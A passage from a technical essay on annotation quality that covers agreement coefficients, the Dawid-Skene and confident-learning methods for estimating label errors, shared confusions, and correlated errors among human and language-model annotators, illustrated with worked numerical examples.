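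By this test, 129 of the 878 labels (about 15 per cent) were errors. On 188 texts (37.6 per cent), annotators rejected something they had written themselves. Without the errors, the texts still had 1.5 labels on average, so much of the variation remained. These rates wouldn't apply to ordinary data, because all 500 texts came from ChaosNLI's collection of contested items.

Asking people to reconsider works well for finding slips but often misses systematic confusion, because an annotator who has misunderstood a category will probably approve the same reason again. The other annotators' judgements help only if those annotators don't share the misunderstanding.

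Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reanalysed these judgements in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* to see where the differences came from. They argue that assuming one shared truth is reasonable if some texts are hard for everyone, but that several stable readings may exist if the differences follow particular people, or particular pairs of people who accept each other's reasons. Judges varied in strictness slightly more than texts varied in difficulty (standard deviations of 1.08 and 0.97 on the model's scale), and the pairings added a smaller effect of 0.48.

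Chew and colleagues conclude that the data fit individual truths better than a single one. Four annotators are thin evidence for this, and a stricter annotator doesn't necessarily read the text differently. Chew and colleagues also warn that two people may agree consistently because they share a rule of thumb, or that experts may form one group and novices another. In either case, a stable pattern of disagreement could still contain plain mistakes.

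Two rounds of human judgement are expensive, so *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) used language models to write and judge the reasons instead. The models gave reasons for practically every label on every text, which suggests that a fluent reason is weak evidence for a label. They then rejected many of their own reasons. Removing the errors the models flagged made a later model better at predicting the distribution of people's labels, and helped more than removing the errors humans had flagged. But these predictions were scored against the crowd's labels, so a confusion that the crowd shares would count as correct.

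Asking the same people again can also distinguish annotators who are torn from those who are convinced, which ChaosNLI's single votes can't do. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, proposed a grid that combines agreement between people with each person's consistency over time:

| | People disagree with one another | People agree with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Each person repeats their label | Varied perspectives | Straightforward text |
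| Each person changes their label | Ambiguous or difficult text, or poor work | Systematic errors, or values that have changed |

In one study, 16 crowd workers labelled 200 texts twice, two weeks apart. The texts came from four tasks, and earlier annotators had disagreed about every text. The workers repeated their own label 74 per cent of the time and matched another worker's label 67 per cent of the time. If nobody held a settled view that differed from other people's, these two figures would be about equal. The small gap suggests that most of the disagreement did not come from firm differences of opinion, though some workers may just have been inattentive.

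The experiment did not validate the grid. Two researchers trained in language technology classified each text as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their agreement was poor to moderate, with kappa between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task, and their final classifications had no significant relation to the grid. A larger study might find a relation. But if experts can't agree on which texts are subjective and which are ambiguous, there is no firm standard for testing the grid.

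The grid also has no proper place for systematic confusion. If everyone shares a confusion, people agree with one another and give the same label each time, so the text seems straightforward. If only some people have it, it falls under difference of perspective. The cell for "systematic errors" covers other problems, such as many people submitting spam. Xu and colleagues, who want to preserve variation, acknowledge that it is still difficult to separate reliably from error.

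### When the trusted label is wrong

The experts who supply trusted labels make mistakes too. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI models 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics and compared their answers with those of the specialists who had contributed the problems. They first marked several answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as wrong, but the specialists then found subtle errors in their own solutions. After the corrections, all of those answers proved right, and the model's final score was 49 out of 50. Two problems had also left a convention unspecified, so the graders had to accept more than one answer.

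These mistakes were found because the model's answers differed from the experts'. The answers were mostly numbers that are hard to guess, so the model was unlikely to match a wrong one by accident. When there are only three labels to choose from, a crowd or a model can easily make the same mistake as an expert, and comparing their labels won't reveal it.

In the invented example, suppose the experts also mislabel 250 of the 2,500 misleading answers as accurate. The trusted labels then show only 2,250 misleading answers. If the experts' mistakes are unrelated to the crowd's, the crowd still appears to call 40 per cent of these accurate. But if all 250 are among the 1,000 answers that the crowd mislabels, only 750 of the crowd's mistakes remain visible. The measured rate falls to 33 per cent, and the crowd looks more accurate than it is because the experts made some of the same mistakes.

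## Why an agreement score cannot show systematic confusion

Most projects lack trusted labels for most of their texts, so they judge label quality by how much annotators agree. They usually report agreement as a single number, which does not show which labels annotators disagree about.

### Kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is misleading when one label dominates. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, describes a search for gene-renaming passages, which made up about 200 of 19,000 words. Two annotators who each marked 200 words, with none in common, would still agree on 98 per cent of the text.

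Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of texts on which two annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. To get *p*ₑ, one multiplies the two annotators' proportions for each label and adds up the products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance.

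Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It estimates the chance disagreement from the pooled labels of all annotators. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) explains that alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, and that it can count some disagreements as worse than others.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still teaches that a kappa above 0.6 is generally acceptable and one above 0.8 is strong. The 0.8 threshold comes from Klaus Krippendorff, who wrote in 1980 that correlations computed from less reliable labels tend to be insignificant. His rule was based on the assumption that disagreement was random, and he advised analysts to check the disagreement for structure. Language researchers adopted the threshold but rarely checked for structure.

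### The same score for different errors

Suppose two annotators sort 300 comments into anger, annoyance and gratitude, and agree on 240. In one project the 60 disagreements are spread evenly, and in another they all fall between anger and annoyance. Rows show the first annotator's label and columns the second's:

| | Even: anger | Even: annoyance | Even: gratitude | Concentrated: anger | Concentrated: annoyance | Concentrated: gratitude |
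|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 80 | 10 | 10 | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Annoyance | 10 | 80 | 10 | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| Gratitude | 10 | 10 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Both annotators use every label 100 times, so *p*ₑ is 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3. With *p*ₒ at 0.8, kappa and alpha are both 0.7 in both projects. Kappa would still be 0.7 if the second annotator chose "annoyance" for 60 of the 100 comments that the first called "anger", and the two agreed on everything else. Kappa's formula uses only the total number of agreements and each annotator's label totals, so it can't distinguish these cases.

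Agreement in the concentrated table is much lower without the easy category. On the 200 comments that the annotators labelled anger or annoyance, they agree 140 times, and kappa is only 0.4. Artstein reports a similar case from real data, in which four annotators rated the coherence of a virtual character's replies from 1 to 5, with an alpha of 0.79. Alpha was only 0.10 for the off-topic replies, which the character gave when it was unsure of the question and which made up about half of the data. The annotators could tell that off-topic replies were generally less coherent, but they couldn't reliably rate one against another.

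Penalising disagreements between neighbouring labels less can hide the problem further. If a disagreement between anger and annoyance counts half as much as other disagreements, alpha stays at 0.70 for the even table but rises to 0.82 for the concentrated one, passing the threshold for strong agreement.

The two kinds of error can reduce a trained model's accuracy by quite different amounts. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports that making 20 per cent of the training labels wrong lowered a classifier's accuracy by 3.4 points when the errors were spread evenly and by 7.4 points when they went to an easily confused class.

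### Reidsma and Carletta's simulation

A model's score can be misleading too, but this is hard to check when the true labels are unknown. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, therefore created 3,000 artificial samples with known labels. Each sample had one of five labels and a single feature with five possible values. The labels were roughly equally common, at 17 to 25 per cent each. The feature predicted the label imperfectly, and Reidsma and Carletta varied the strength of this relationship in eight steps.

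They then corrupted the labels to imitate human mistakes, producing 200 versions with kappas from 0 to 1. To calculate each kappa, they simulated a second annotator who made the same number of mistakes. They trained a neural network on 2,000 samples with corrupted labels and scored it twice on the other 1,000, first against the corrupted labels, as a real project would, and then against the uncorrupted ones.

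When the errors were random, the network's real performance was better than its measured performance. The network did not learn the errors, even when kappa was very low, because they had no pattern. Wrong test labels caused some of its correct predictions to be counted as mistakes. The gap between real and measured performance was largest when the feature predicted the label well.

When the simulated annotators instead overused the least common label, the network learned to overuse it too, and below a certain kappa its measured performance was better than its real performance. When the feature was a very strong predictor, this happened below a kappa of about 0.55. For moderate and strong relationships, it happened at values that researchers commonly tolerate, between 0.67 and 0.8. For a weak relationship, it could happen even at a kappa above 0.8.

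Using alpha instead of kappa or changing the amount of data made little difference. But a weak relationship leaves a model little to learn, and Reidsma and Carletta leave open how strong the relationships in real language data are. Real annotators also make a mixture of random and patterned errors. The simulation shows that no kappa threshold is safe in general, but a particular project can't use it to work out how inflated its own score is.

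### Why the test set rewards copied errors

Developers usually split one set of labelled texts into a part for training and a part for testing, so both parts contain the same kinds of mistakes. Suppose that in the invented example, the 1,000 misleading answers that the crowd labelled "accurate" have something recognisable in common, such as containing only true sentences. Two models are tested on all 10,000 answers:

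| Model | Score against the crowd's labels | Score against the true classes |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the true class | 79.7% | 100% |
| Gives the true class, except that it calls those 1,000 answers accurate | 89.7% | 90% |

Each time a model copies one of the crowd's errors, it gains a point on a test labelled by the crowd and loses a point when scored against the true labels. A developer who trusts the crowd-labelled test would pick the worse model. If the errors were random, a model couldn't predict which answers the crowd had mislabelled, so it couldn't gain points this way.

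Artstein objected that Reidsma and Carletta used only synthetic errors, and that nobody had yet shown the effect in a real annotation task. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, later found inflated scores with real errors. They used 1,827 tweets in which both experts and a crowd had labelled each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. The crowd's majority label differed from the experts' label for 20.5 per cent of the words. A language model trained on the crowd's labels scored 89.3 per cent when tested against crowd labels, but 82.0 per cent against expert labels. A model that matched the experts perfectly would have scored about 79.5 per cent against the crowd labels.

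In three other datasets, each with 5 per cent errors added, the measured score was about 3 to 4 points below the true one. One of these used the same tweets but took its errors from individual workers instead of the majority. The crowd-majority data had about four times as many errors, but this alone doesn't explain the reversal, because more random errors would have lowered the measured score further. The experiment compared test scores, not kappas, so it answers only part of Artstein's objection. Cook and Klawa (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of AI*, also report misleadingly good scores for image models when the training and validation data contain the same systematic errors.

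A model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other without having learned their shared errors. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated two annotators who followed the same rule with a lot of random variation. The annotators' kappa with each other averaged 0.16, while a model trained on their labels reached about 0.35 with them, because it had learned the rule without the variation. A score above human agreement may therefore mean that the model has averaged out random errors or that it has learned shared ones.

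### Looking for structure in the disagreements

James recommends reporting how disagreement varies across classes alongside the coefficient. Several simple checks can reveal patterns, though each has gaps.

A **pairwise matrix**, the kind of table used for the 300 comments, has one annotator's labels in the rows and the other's in the columns. It shows which labels annotators disagree about, but it can hide the direction of their mistakes. If two annotators in the invented example err independently at the rates in the confusion matrix, they disagree on about 2,850 of the 10,000 answers, and 59 per cent of these disagreements are between "accurate" and "misleading". The table therefore identifies the right pair. But because both annotators lean the same way, the expected count is 842 in each direction, even though they mark 40 per cent of misleading answers accurate and only 6 per cent of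 accurate answers misleading.

One can calculate kappa for a single label by merging all the others into "other". *Modeling Patterns of Agreement and Disagreement* (Agresti, 1992) notes that if annotators use the labels in the same proportions, the overall kappa is a weighted average of these per-class values. In the even table, all three per-class values are 0.70. In the concentrated table, they are 0.55 for anger, 0.55 for annoyance and 1.00 for gratitude. In the invented example, kappa is 0.44 overall but only 0.23 for "misleading", compared with 0.50 for "accurate" and 0.56 for "false".

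Agresti also analysed the judgements of two pathologists who sorted 118 tissue slides into four stages, from healthy to invasive cancer. Their overall kappa was 0.49, but the per-class values ranged from 0.78 for healthy slides to 0.25 for the next stage, abnormal cell growth. A low value shows that people disagree about a label, but not which other label they confuse it with. With 77 labels, as in BANKING77, one would still need the matrix to find out.

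If one annotator uses a label much more than another, at least one of them is probably biased. In *Development and Use of a Gold-Standard Data Set for Subjectivity Classifications* (Wiebe, Bruce and O'Hara, 1999), judges marked 504 sentences and clauses from newspaper articles as subjective or objective. One judge called 220 of them subjective and another called 292 subjective. These two disagreed on 110 items, and on 91 of those the second judge chose "subjective" and the first "objective". Their kappa of 0.57 doesn't show that the disagreements went mostly in one direction.

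Comparing how often two annotators use each label can show that they separate the categories differently, but not who is right. The comparison also fails when both overuse the same label equally, or when opposite disagreements cancel, as in the concentrated table, where both annotators use every label exactly 100 times.

Reidsma and Carletta suggest taking only the texts on which two annotators disagree and testing whether one annotator's labels are associated with the other's. If one annotator tends to mark rhetorical questions as yes/no questions and the other labels both kinds correctly, the labels should be associated. They argue that if the disagreements are random, there should be no association.

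This needs a correction because removing the agreements makes the two annotators' labels related. If the first annotator chose "anger", the second must have chosen something else. An ordinary chi-square test, which compares each count with the one expected if the labels were unrelated, gives a value of 30 for the evenly spread disagreements. Values above 9.5 normally count as significant, so the test would wrongly suggest systematic confusion.

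Agresti describes a model called quasi-independence that allows for the missing agreements. It correctly shows no pattern in the even table, but it also shows none in the concentrated one. The model fits that table if we assume that the annotators never use "gratitude" when they disagree.

The test does better with two separate confusions. Suppose there are four labels in two similar pairs, and all 60 disagreements fall within those pairs, 15 in each of the four cells. The model predicts 5 disagreements in each of the 12 off-diagonal cells, so it fits very badly. The model also fitted the pathologists' ratings poorly, because even when they disagreed, a higher rating from one tended to go with a higher rating from the other. Reidsma and Carletta acknowledge that their test can miss patterns, for example when too few texts have labels from both annotators.

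### Confusion that annotators share

All of these checks compare annotators with each other, so they count a shared mistake as agreement. If errors were independent, two annotators in the invented example would both choose "accurate" for about 5,480 answers, and about 400 of those would be misleading. If every annotator mislabelled the same 2,030 answers in the same way, kappa would be 1 for every class, the label shares would match and there would be no disagreements to test. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) makes the same point about teams that are perfectly reliable but share a misconception. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that annotation errors can lead researchers to wrong conclusions even when agreement is high.

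Agreement can improve as the labels get worse. If a project tells its annotators to mark an answer accurate whenever each of its sentences is true, they will probably agree more often, but they will also mark most of the misleading answers accurate.

Discussion among annotators can have a similar effect. In Wiebe and colleagues' study, three of the four judges discussed their differences after the first round, and the team revised the instructions. On a new set of texts, kappa between two of the three rose from 0.60 to 0.76. The judge who missed the discussion also got the revised instructions, but agreed with the others about as little as before. Kappa would rise whether the discussion cleared up real misunderstandings or the judges simply adopted one person's reading, so the score can't show which happened.

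Expert labels for even a sample of texts can reveal a confusion that annotators share, provided the experts don't share it too. Without expert labels, a project can estimate each annotator's confusion matrix from texts that several people labeled, but this requires assumptions about how the annotators' errors are related.

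## Estimating confusion without trusted labels

When several people label the same texts, their agreements and disagreements give some evidence of how accurate each person is. If two annotators usually agree and a third often differs from both, the third is probably making mistakes, and comparing their labels shows which ones. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, turned this idea into a procedure that estimates a confusion matrix for each annotator and the probability of each class for each text. Their data were medical records in which several doctors had taken the same patient's history and nobody knew the true answers.

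### Dawid and Skene's method

If we knew the true classes, we could count each annotator's mistakes. If we knew how often each annotator makes each mistake, we could work out the most likely true classes. Dawid and Skene's method starts with a rough guess at the classes and alternates between the two calculations:

1. For each text, take the share of votes for each class as the probability that the text belongs to it.
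2. Use these probabilities to estimate how common each class is and to fill in a confusion matrix for every annotator.
3. Use the matrices to recalculate the class probabilities of every text.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Let *T*ᵢₖ be the current probability that text *i* belongs to class *k*. In step 2, the estimated share of class *k*, written πₖ, is the average of *T*ᵢₖ over all texts. The entry in annotator *j*'s matrix for true class *k* and label *l* is

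θⱼ(*k*, *l*) = (sum of *T*ᵢₖ over texts that *j* labelled *l*) / (sum of *T*ᵢₖ over all texts that *j* labelled)

This is ordinary counting, except that a text with a 70 per cent chance of being misleading counts as 0.7 of a misleading text. Step 3 applies Bayes' rule, where *y*ᵢⱼ is the label that annotator *j* gave text *i*:

*T*ᵢₖ = πₖ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(*k*, *y*ᵢⱼ) / Σₘ πₘ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(*m*, *y*ᵢⱼ)

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal label nine answers as accurate or misleading. The last three columns show the probability that an answer is accurate.

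| Answers | Ana | Ben | Cal | Vote share | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | accurate | accurate | accurate | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | misleading | misleading | accurate | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 3 | misleading | accurate | misleading | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 1 | misleading | accurate | accurate | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.47 |

The vote shares add up to 4.67 accurate answers and 4.33 misleading ones, so the estimated class shares are 0.519 and 0.481. Ben said "accurate" for six answers: both in the top row, three with a vote share of 0.33, and the one with 0.67. Together these count as 3.67 accurate answers and 2.33 misleading ones. Ben's estimated chance of calling an answer accurate is therefore 3.67/4.67 = 0.786 when it is accurate and 2.33/4.33 = 0.538 when it is misleading. Cal's figures are identical. Ana's estimated chance of calling an answer misleading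 is 0.571 when it is accurate and 1 when it is misleading.

For the answer in the last row, step 3 compares two products:

- accurate: 0.519 × 0.571 × 0.786 × 0.786 = 0.183
- misleading: 0.481 × 1 × 0.538 × 0.538 = 0.140

The probability that this answer is accurate is therefore 0.183/(0.183 + 0.140) = 0.57, down from 0.67. It drops below one half in the third round and then approaches zero, so the method labels the answer "misleading" despite two votes for "accurate". Whenever Ana labelled one of the other answers "misleading", either Ben or Cal agreed, while Ben and Cal contradicted each other six times. In the end, the method estimates that Ana made no mistakes and that Ben and Cal each labelled four of the seven misleading answers "accurate". Nine answers are too few to produce reliable matrices, but the same calculation applies to thousands of answers.

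Dawid and Skene describe their algorithm as "slow but sure". Each round fits the observed labels at least as well as the one before, but the algorithm can settle on a solution that is not the best available.

### Why two annotators are not enough

The method multiplies the annotators' probabilities together, which is valid only if their errors are independent given the true class. For example, once we know that an answer is misleading, learning that Ben called it accurate must not change the chance that Cal did too.

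Even if two annotators make independent errors, their labels alone don't show how accurate each annotator is. Suppose two classes are equally common and the annotators agree on 82 per cent of the texts, with disagreements split evenly between the two directions. Both annotators could be right 90 per cent of the time, or one could be perfect and the other right 82 per cent of the time. Both explanations predict the same table of labels, so collecting more texts would not help tell them apart.

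A third annotator who is right 80 per cent of the time can show whether the first two are equally accurate or one of them is perfect. If the first two are equally accurate, the third agrees with each of them on 74 per cent of texts. If one is perfect, the third agrees with that person on 80 per cent and with the other on about 69 per cent.

Counting unknowns also shows that two annotators are too few. With two classes, each annotator's confusion matrix contains two unknown numbers, and the share of the first class is also unknown. Two annotators therefore leave five unknowns, but their joint labels supply only three independent numbers, because the four cells of the table must add up to 1. Three annotators leave seven unknowns and supply seven numbers. With three classes, two annotators supply 8 numbers for 14 unknowns, and three supply 26 for 20. Having enough numbers does not guarantee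 a unique solution, because an annotator who labels at random adds no information. The three annotators don't all have to label every text, as long as their work overlaps enough.

Annotators also have to be better than chance, because a model can fit the labels equally well whether everyone uses "accurate" and "misleading" correctly or everyone swaps them. Starting the estimation from vote shares selects the solution in which most annotators are right, so the estimates will be wrong if most annotators swap the two classes.

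### Word senses on Mechanical Turk

Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), tried Dawid and Skene's method on a task with many similar categories. Annotators read a sentence and chose the dictionary sense of one word in it, such as "help" or "date". Trained students had already labelled about 1,000 sentences for each of 45 words. Passonneau and Carpenter then collected up to 25 labels for each sentence from 228 Mechanical Turk workers and applied the method to those labels.

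The students' agreement had been poor, with an alpha below 0.50 for 20 of the words. Even so, for 42 of the 45 words, the method gave one sense a probability of 0.99 or more in at least about 80 per cent of the sentences. For "help", where the students' alpha was only 0.26, the figure was 81 per cent. The matrices also showed individual workers' habits. When one worker chose the first sense of "help", the true sense was often the sixth, according to the model.

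The crowd's labels cost $0.33 per sentence, and the students' cost $0.70. Passonneau and Carpenter conclude that the crowd's labels are at least as good, but they had no independent truth to test this against. The model also assumes independent errors when it calculates the 0.99, so if 25 people share a misreading, it counts their agreement as 25 separate pieces of evidence. For "meet", students often chose "fill or meet a want or need" where most workers preferred "satisfy a condition or restriction". A later edition of the dictionary dropped the workers' sense, so the two definitions may have been too close for either group to be clearly wrong.

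Passonneau and Carpenter knew about the problem from an earlier project on finding names in text, where annotators had tended to miss the same difficult names. Passonneau and Carpenter left text difficulty out of their model to keep it simple. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) later added difficulty because Dawid and Skene's model fails to reproduce patterns in real ratings.

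### Confident learning

Many datasets keep only one label per text, so annotators' answers can't be compared. Confident learning, which Curtis Northcutt, Lu Jiang and Isaac Chuang introduced in 2019, instead uses a classifier to estimate the joint table of given and true labels, like the one for the 10,000 answers in the invented example.

The first step is to train a classifier on the given labels and use it to predict class probabilities for texts it has not seen. These out-of-sample probabilities usually come from splitting the data into parts, for example five, then training on four and predicting the fifth, until every text has a prediction. If the classifier had already seen a text in training, it could memorise a wrong label and then predict that same label.

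Next, one sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability the classifier gives that class on texts labeled with it. A text's apparent true label is the most probable class among those for which its probability reaches the threshold. One then counts the texts for each pair of given and apparent true labels, leaving out texts that reach no threshold. Finally, one scales up the counts for each given label to match that label's total in the dataset.

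In the invented example, suppose a classifier has learned exactly how often the crowd gives each label to each class, but can't tell one misleading answer from another. It gives every misleading answer the probabilities in that row of the confusion matrix, 0.40 for "accurate", 0.50 for "misleading" and 0.10 for "false". The thresholds are 0.83, 0.37 and 0.63. A misleading answer therefore reaches only the threshold for "misleading", whatever label the crowd gave it. The method also classifies answers in the other two classes correctly. It finds all 1,000 misleading answers that the crowd labelled "accurate" without using any trusted labels.

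The method would work even if the crowd called 55 per cent of misleading answers accurate and only 35 per cent misleading, because the thresholds compensate for a label that annotators underuse. The classifier would then give "accurate" the highest probability for these answers, but the thresholds would change to 0.84 for "accurate" and 0.25 for "misleading", and the answers would still reach only the threshold for "misleading".

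Real classifiers can be overconfident or miss a distinction altogether, so a flagged text is only a suspected error, like the 965 questions that a similar program flagged in BANKING77. The calculation above also depends on every misleading answer having the same chance of passing.

### When the same texts fool everyone

Suppose instead that half of the misleading answers are subtle and fool each annotator with probability 0.7, while the other half are clumsy and fool each annotator with probability 0.1. The average is still 0.40, so the confusion matrix doesn't change. With three annotators, most choose "accurate" on 78.4 per cent of the subtle answers and 2.8 per cent of the clumsy ones, or 40.6 per cent overall. If every misleading answer had a 0.40 chance of fooling each annotator, the overall figure would be 35.2 per cent.

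More annotators make the difference larger:

| Annotators per answer | All answers at 0.40 | Half at 0.7, half at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 35% | 41% |
| 9 | 27% | 45% |
| 25 | 15% | 49% |
| No limit | 0% | 50% |

The table shows how often a majority calls a misleading answer accurate. In the mixed case, each added annotator makes the majority more likely to be right about clumsy answers but more likely to be wrong about subtle ones. A project that bought extra labels to improve quality would do worse on this class than if it had asked one person.

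Dawid and Skene's method doesn't solve this, because it groups texts that attract similar votes. About subtle misleading answers, 70 per cent of annotators are fooled and accept them, which is closer to the acceptance rate for accurate answers (92 per cent) than for clumsy misleading ones (10 per cent). With many annotators, the best fit puts the subtle answers in the "accurate" class. The method would then estimate that annotators accept only about 10 per cent of misleading answers, when the true figure is 40 per cent.

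Confident learning fails in much the same way if the classifier can recognise subtle answers. Suppose it gives subtle answers probabilities of 0.7 for "accurate", 0.2 for "misleading" and 0.1 for "false", and gives clumsy answers 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The subtle answers then reach none of the thresholds, so the method doesn't count them. After rescaling, it estimates that about 144 misleading answers carry the label "accurate", when the true number is 1,000. The estimate is worse than it would be with a weaker classifier, because this one has learned which answers people tend to mislabel.

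### A matrix that all annotators share

In *Learning from Crowds by Modeling Common Confusions*, Chu, Ma and Wang (2021) found mistakes shared by many annotators in two datasets labelled on Mechanical Turk. Among the people who labelled photographs, 61.0 per cent mistook a street for "inside city" and 44.1 per cent mistook open country for forest. Among those who labelled music clips, 63.6 per cent labelled metal as rock. These figures are the percentage of annotators who made each mistake, not how often they made it.

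Their model gives each annotator a personal confusion matrix, as Dawid and Skene do, and adds one matrix for everybody. Each label comes from one of the two:

P(label) = ω × P(label | shared matrix) + (1 − ω) × P(label | personal matrix)

The weight ω is the probability that this annotator follows the common habit on this item. A small neural network estimates it from the item's features and the annotator's identity. Chu and colleagues train this network, both kinds of matrix and the classifier together on the crowd's labels. Because the shared and personal matrices could otherwise end up the same, they add a term to the training objective that favors differences between them.

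Accuracy on test data was as follows:

| Training method | Photographs | Music |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 79.83% | 72.53% |
| Best of the seven other methods | 85.33% | 81.92% |
| Shared and personal matrices | 87.12% | 84.06% |
| The same, without the term that separates them | 85.68% | 82.14% |

The gain was larger where annotators shared a confusion. For the open country category, the model's accuracy was 67.21 per cent, compared with 54.19 per cent for the competing method that did best on photographs overall. But the shared matrix alone hardly beat the best competing method on either dataset, so most of the overall advantage depends on forcing the matrices to differ. In simulated data without shared confusion, the model did about as well as the others.

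Neither dataset contains text, and both are small. One has 1,000 labelled photographs and the other has 700 clips. The model also needs something to reveal the shared mistake, such as an annotator who doesn't make it or similar items that people label correctly. If everybody makes the same mistake on texts that look different from all the others, no calculation on the labels alone can detect it.

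### Annotators who use chatbots

Annotators' answers are less likely to be independent when they come from the same source. Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (404 Media) that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. One contractor said that people use AI "all the time". Two of the contractors Cox interviewed worked for Mercor, which says it prohibits the practice and removes anyone it catches.

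An internal document tells the contractors who check others' work not to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable. Instead, they should look for an overall pattern, with warning signs that include repetitive wording and finishing very fast. These signs help with written critiques, but a label such as "accurate" has no wording to inspect. Cox's evidence, a handful of interviews and some documents, shows that the practice exists but not how common it is.

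If Ben and Cal both paste each answer into the same chatbot and copy its label, while Ana works alone, the chatbot's label is always the majority label. If the chatbot makes mistakes at the same rates as a person in the invented example, majority voting passes 40 per cent of misleading answers instead of 35. Dawid and Skene's method makes the problem worse, because the solution that treats the chatbot's label as the truth fits the data perfectly. Ben and Cal then appear to make no mistakes, and every difference between Ana and the chatbot counts as Ana's mistake.

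By comparison, careless annotators are easy to handle. Another contractor told Cox of choosing between responses at random, or deliberately picking the worst one. Someone who chooses at random gets a matrix with identical rows, and their labels then have no influence on the result. Someone who always picks the worse response is as informative as someone who always picks the better one, provided that most of the others are honest. (Mixing the two, as this contractor did, makes the labels less informative.)

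### Language models as annotators

Some projects use several language models instead of people to label text, hoping that models from different companies will make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families, all from 2024 or 2025. The models labelled 1,000 texts from each of the three parts of ChaosNLI, which has 100 human labels per text, and Kohli treated the majority human label as correct.

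Kohli measured the models' independence with a formula from survey statistics:

*n*ₑ = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Here *k* is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. The result, *n*ₑ, is the number of independent voters equivalent to the panel. On the first part of ChaosNLI, φ was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent voters. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise *n*ₑ above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

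The majority vote was right on 72.0 per cent of these texts, and the best single model on 71.8 per cent. Kohli estimates that nine models with the same individual confusion matrices would have reached about 94 per cent if their errors had been independent. Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7 per cent, slightly below the majority vote. On the other two parts, it scored 0.1 points lower than the majority vote and 0.8 points higher.

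All nine models were wrong together on 51 texts, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. In half of these shared errors, the models labelled something a contradiction when it wasn't, although contradictions made up only 16.5 per cent of the texts. Models from seven families share this systematic confusion. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time.

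Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings, since ChaosNLI consists of contested texts. That can't be the whole explanation, because the panel was worth only 2.67 independent votes even on texts where at least 80 per cent of people agreed. Ten human labels drawn at random were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, so people share errors too, though apparently fewer. This comparison is rough because it treats all annotators as interchangeable.

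Models also share errors on other tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected from random guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. Most of the models in these studies are now old, but the link between accuracy and shared errors gives little reason to expect better models to make more independent errors.

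Choosing models that differ from each other helps somewhat. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how differently 38 models construct their answers by checking how well pairs of responses compress together. With majority voting, groups of five models that were diverse by this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups.

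Combining the labels in a way that accounts for dependence between judges can also help. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove that methods which assume independence can keep mislabeling a fixed share of texts no matter how many judges are added, even if each judge is better than chance. In their example, judges tend to vote alike on texts of one class, whether rightly or wrongly, but not on texts of the other. A method that assumes independence treats a near-unanimous wrong vote as overwhelming evidence. A method that models this pattern can infer the class from the near-unanimity itself, whichever label the judges chose, and its error rate approaches zero as judges are added. It needs a correct model of the dependence, though, and near-unanimity doesn't help it detect a mistake that all judges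 make on texts that otherwise look ordinary.

*AGORA* (2026), a method for combining the ratings of several language models, has the same limit. According to the paper, a result learned only from the models' ratings inherits any bias that all the models share, so it should not replace human evaluation where the stakes are high.

A project that can get only a few trusted labels should use them on texts where all the annotators agree. In the invented example with three annotators, about 3.3 per cent of the answers unanimously labelled "accurate" would be misleading if errors were independent, compared with 8.4 per cent under the mixture of subtle and clumsy answers. An expert who checked 200 of these answers would expect to find about 7 misleading ones in the first case and about 17 in the second.

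## How a classifier responds to random and to systematic label errors

Some of a crowd's mistakes always end up in the training data because checking every label is too expensive. Their effect on a classifier depends on which labels and texts they fall on, as well as on how many there are. A classifier may still learn the right answers when more than half of the labels are wrong, but it may also learn to repeat the crowd's mistakes when only a fifth are wrong.

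### Three assumptions about errors

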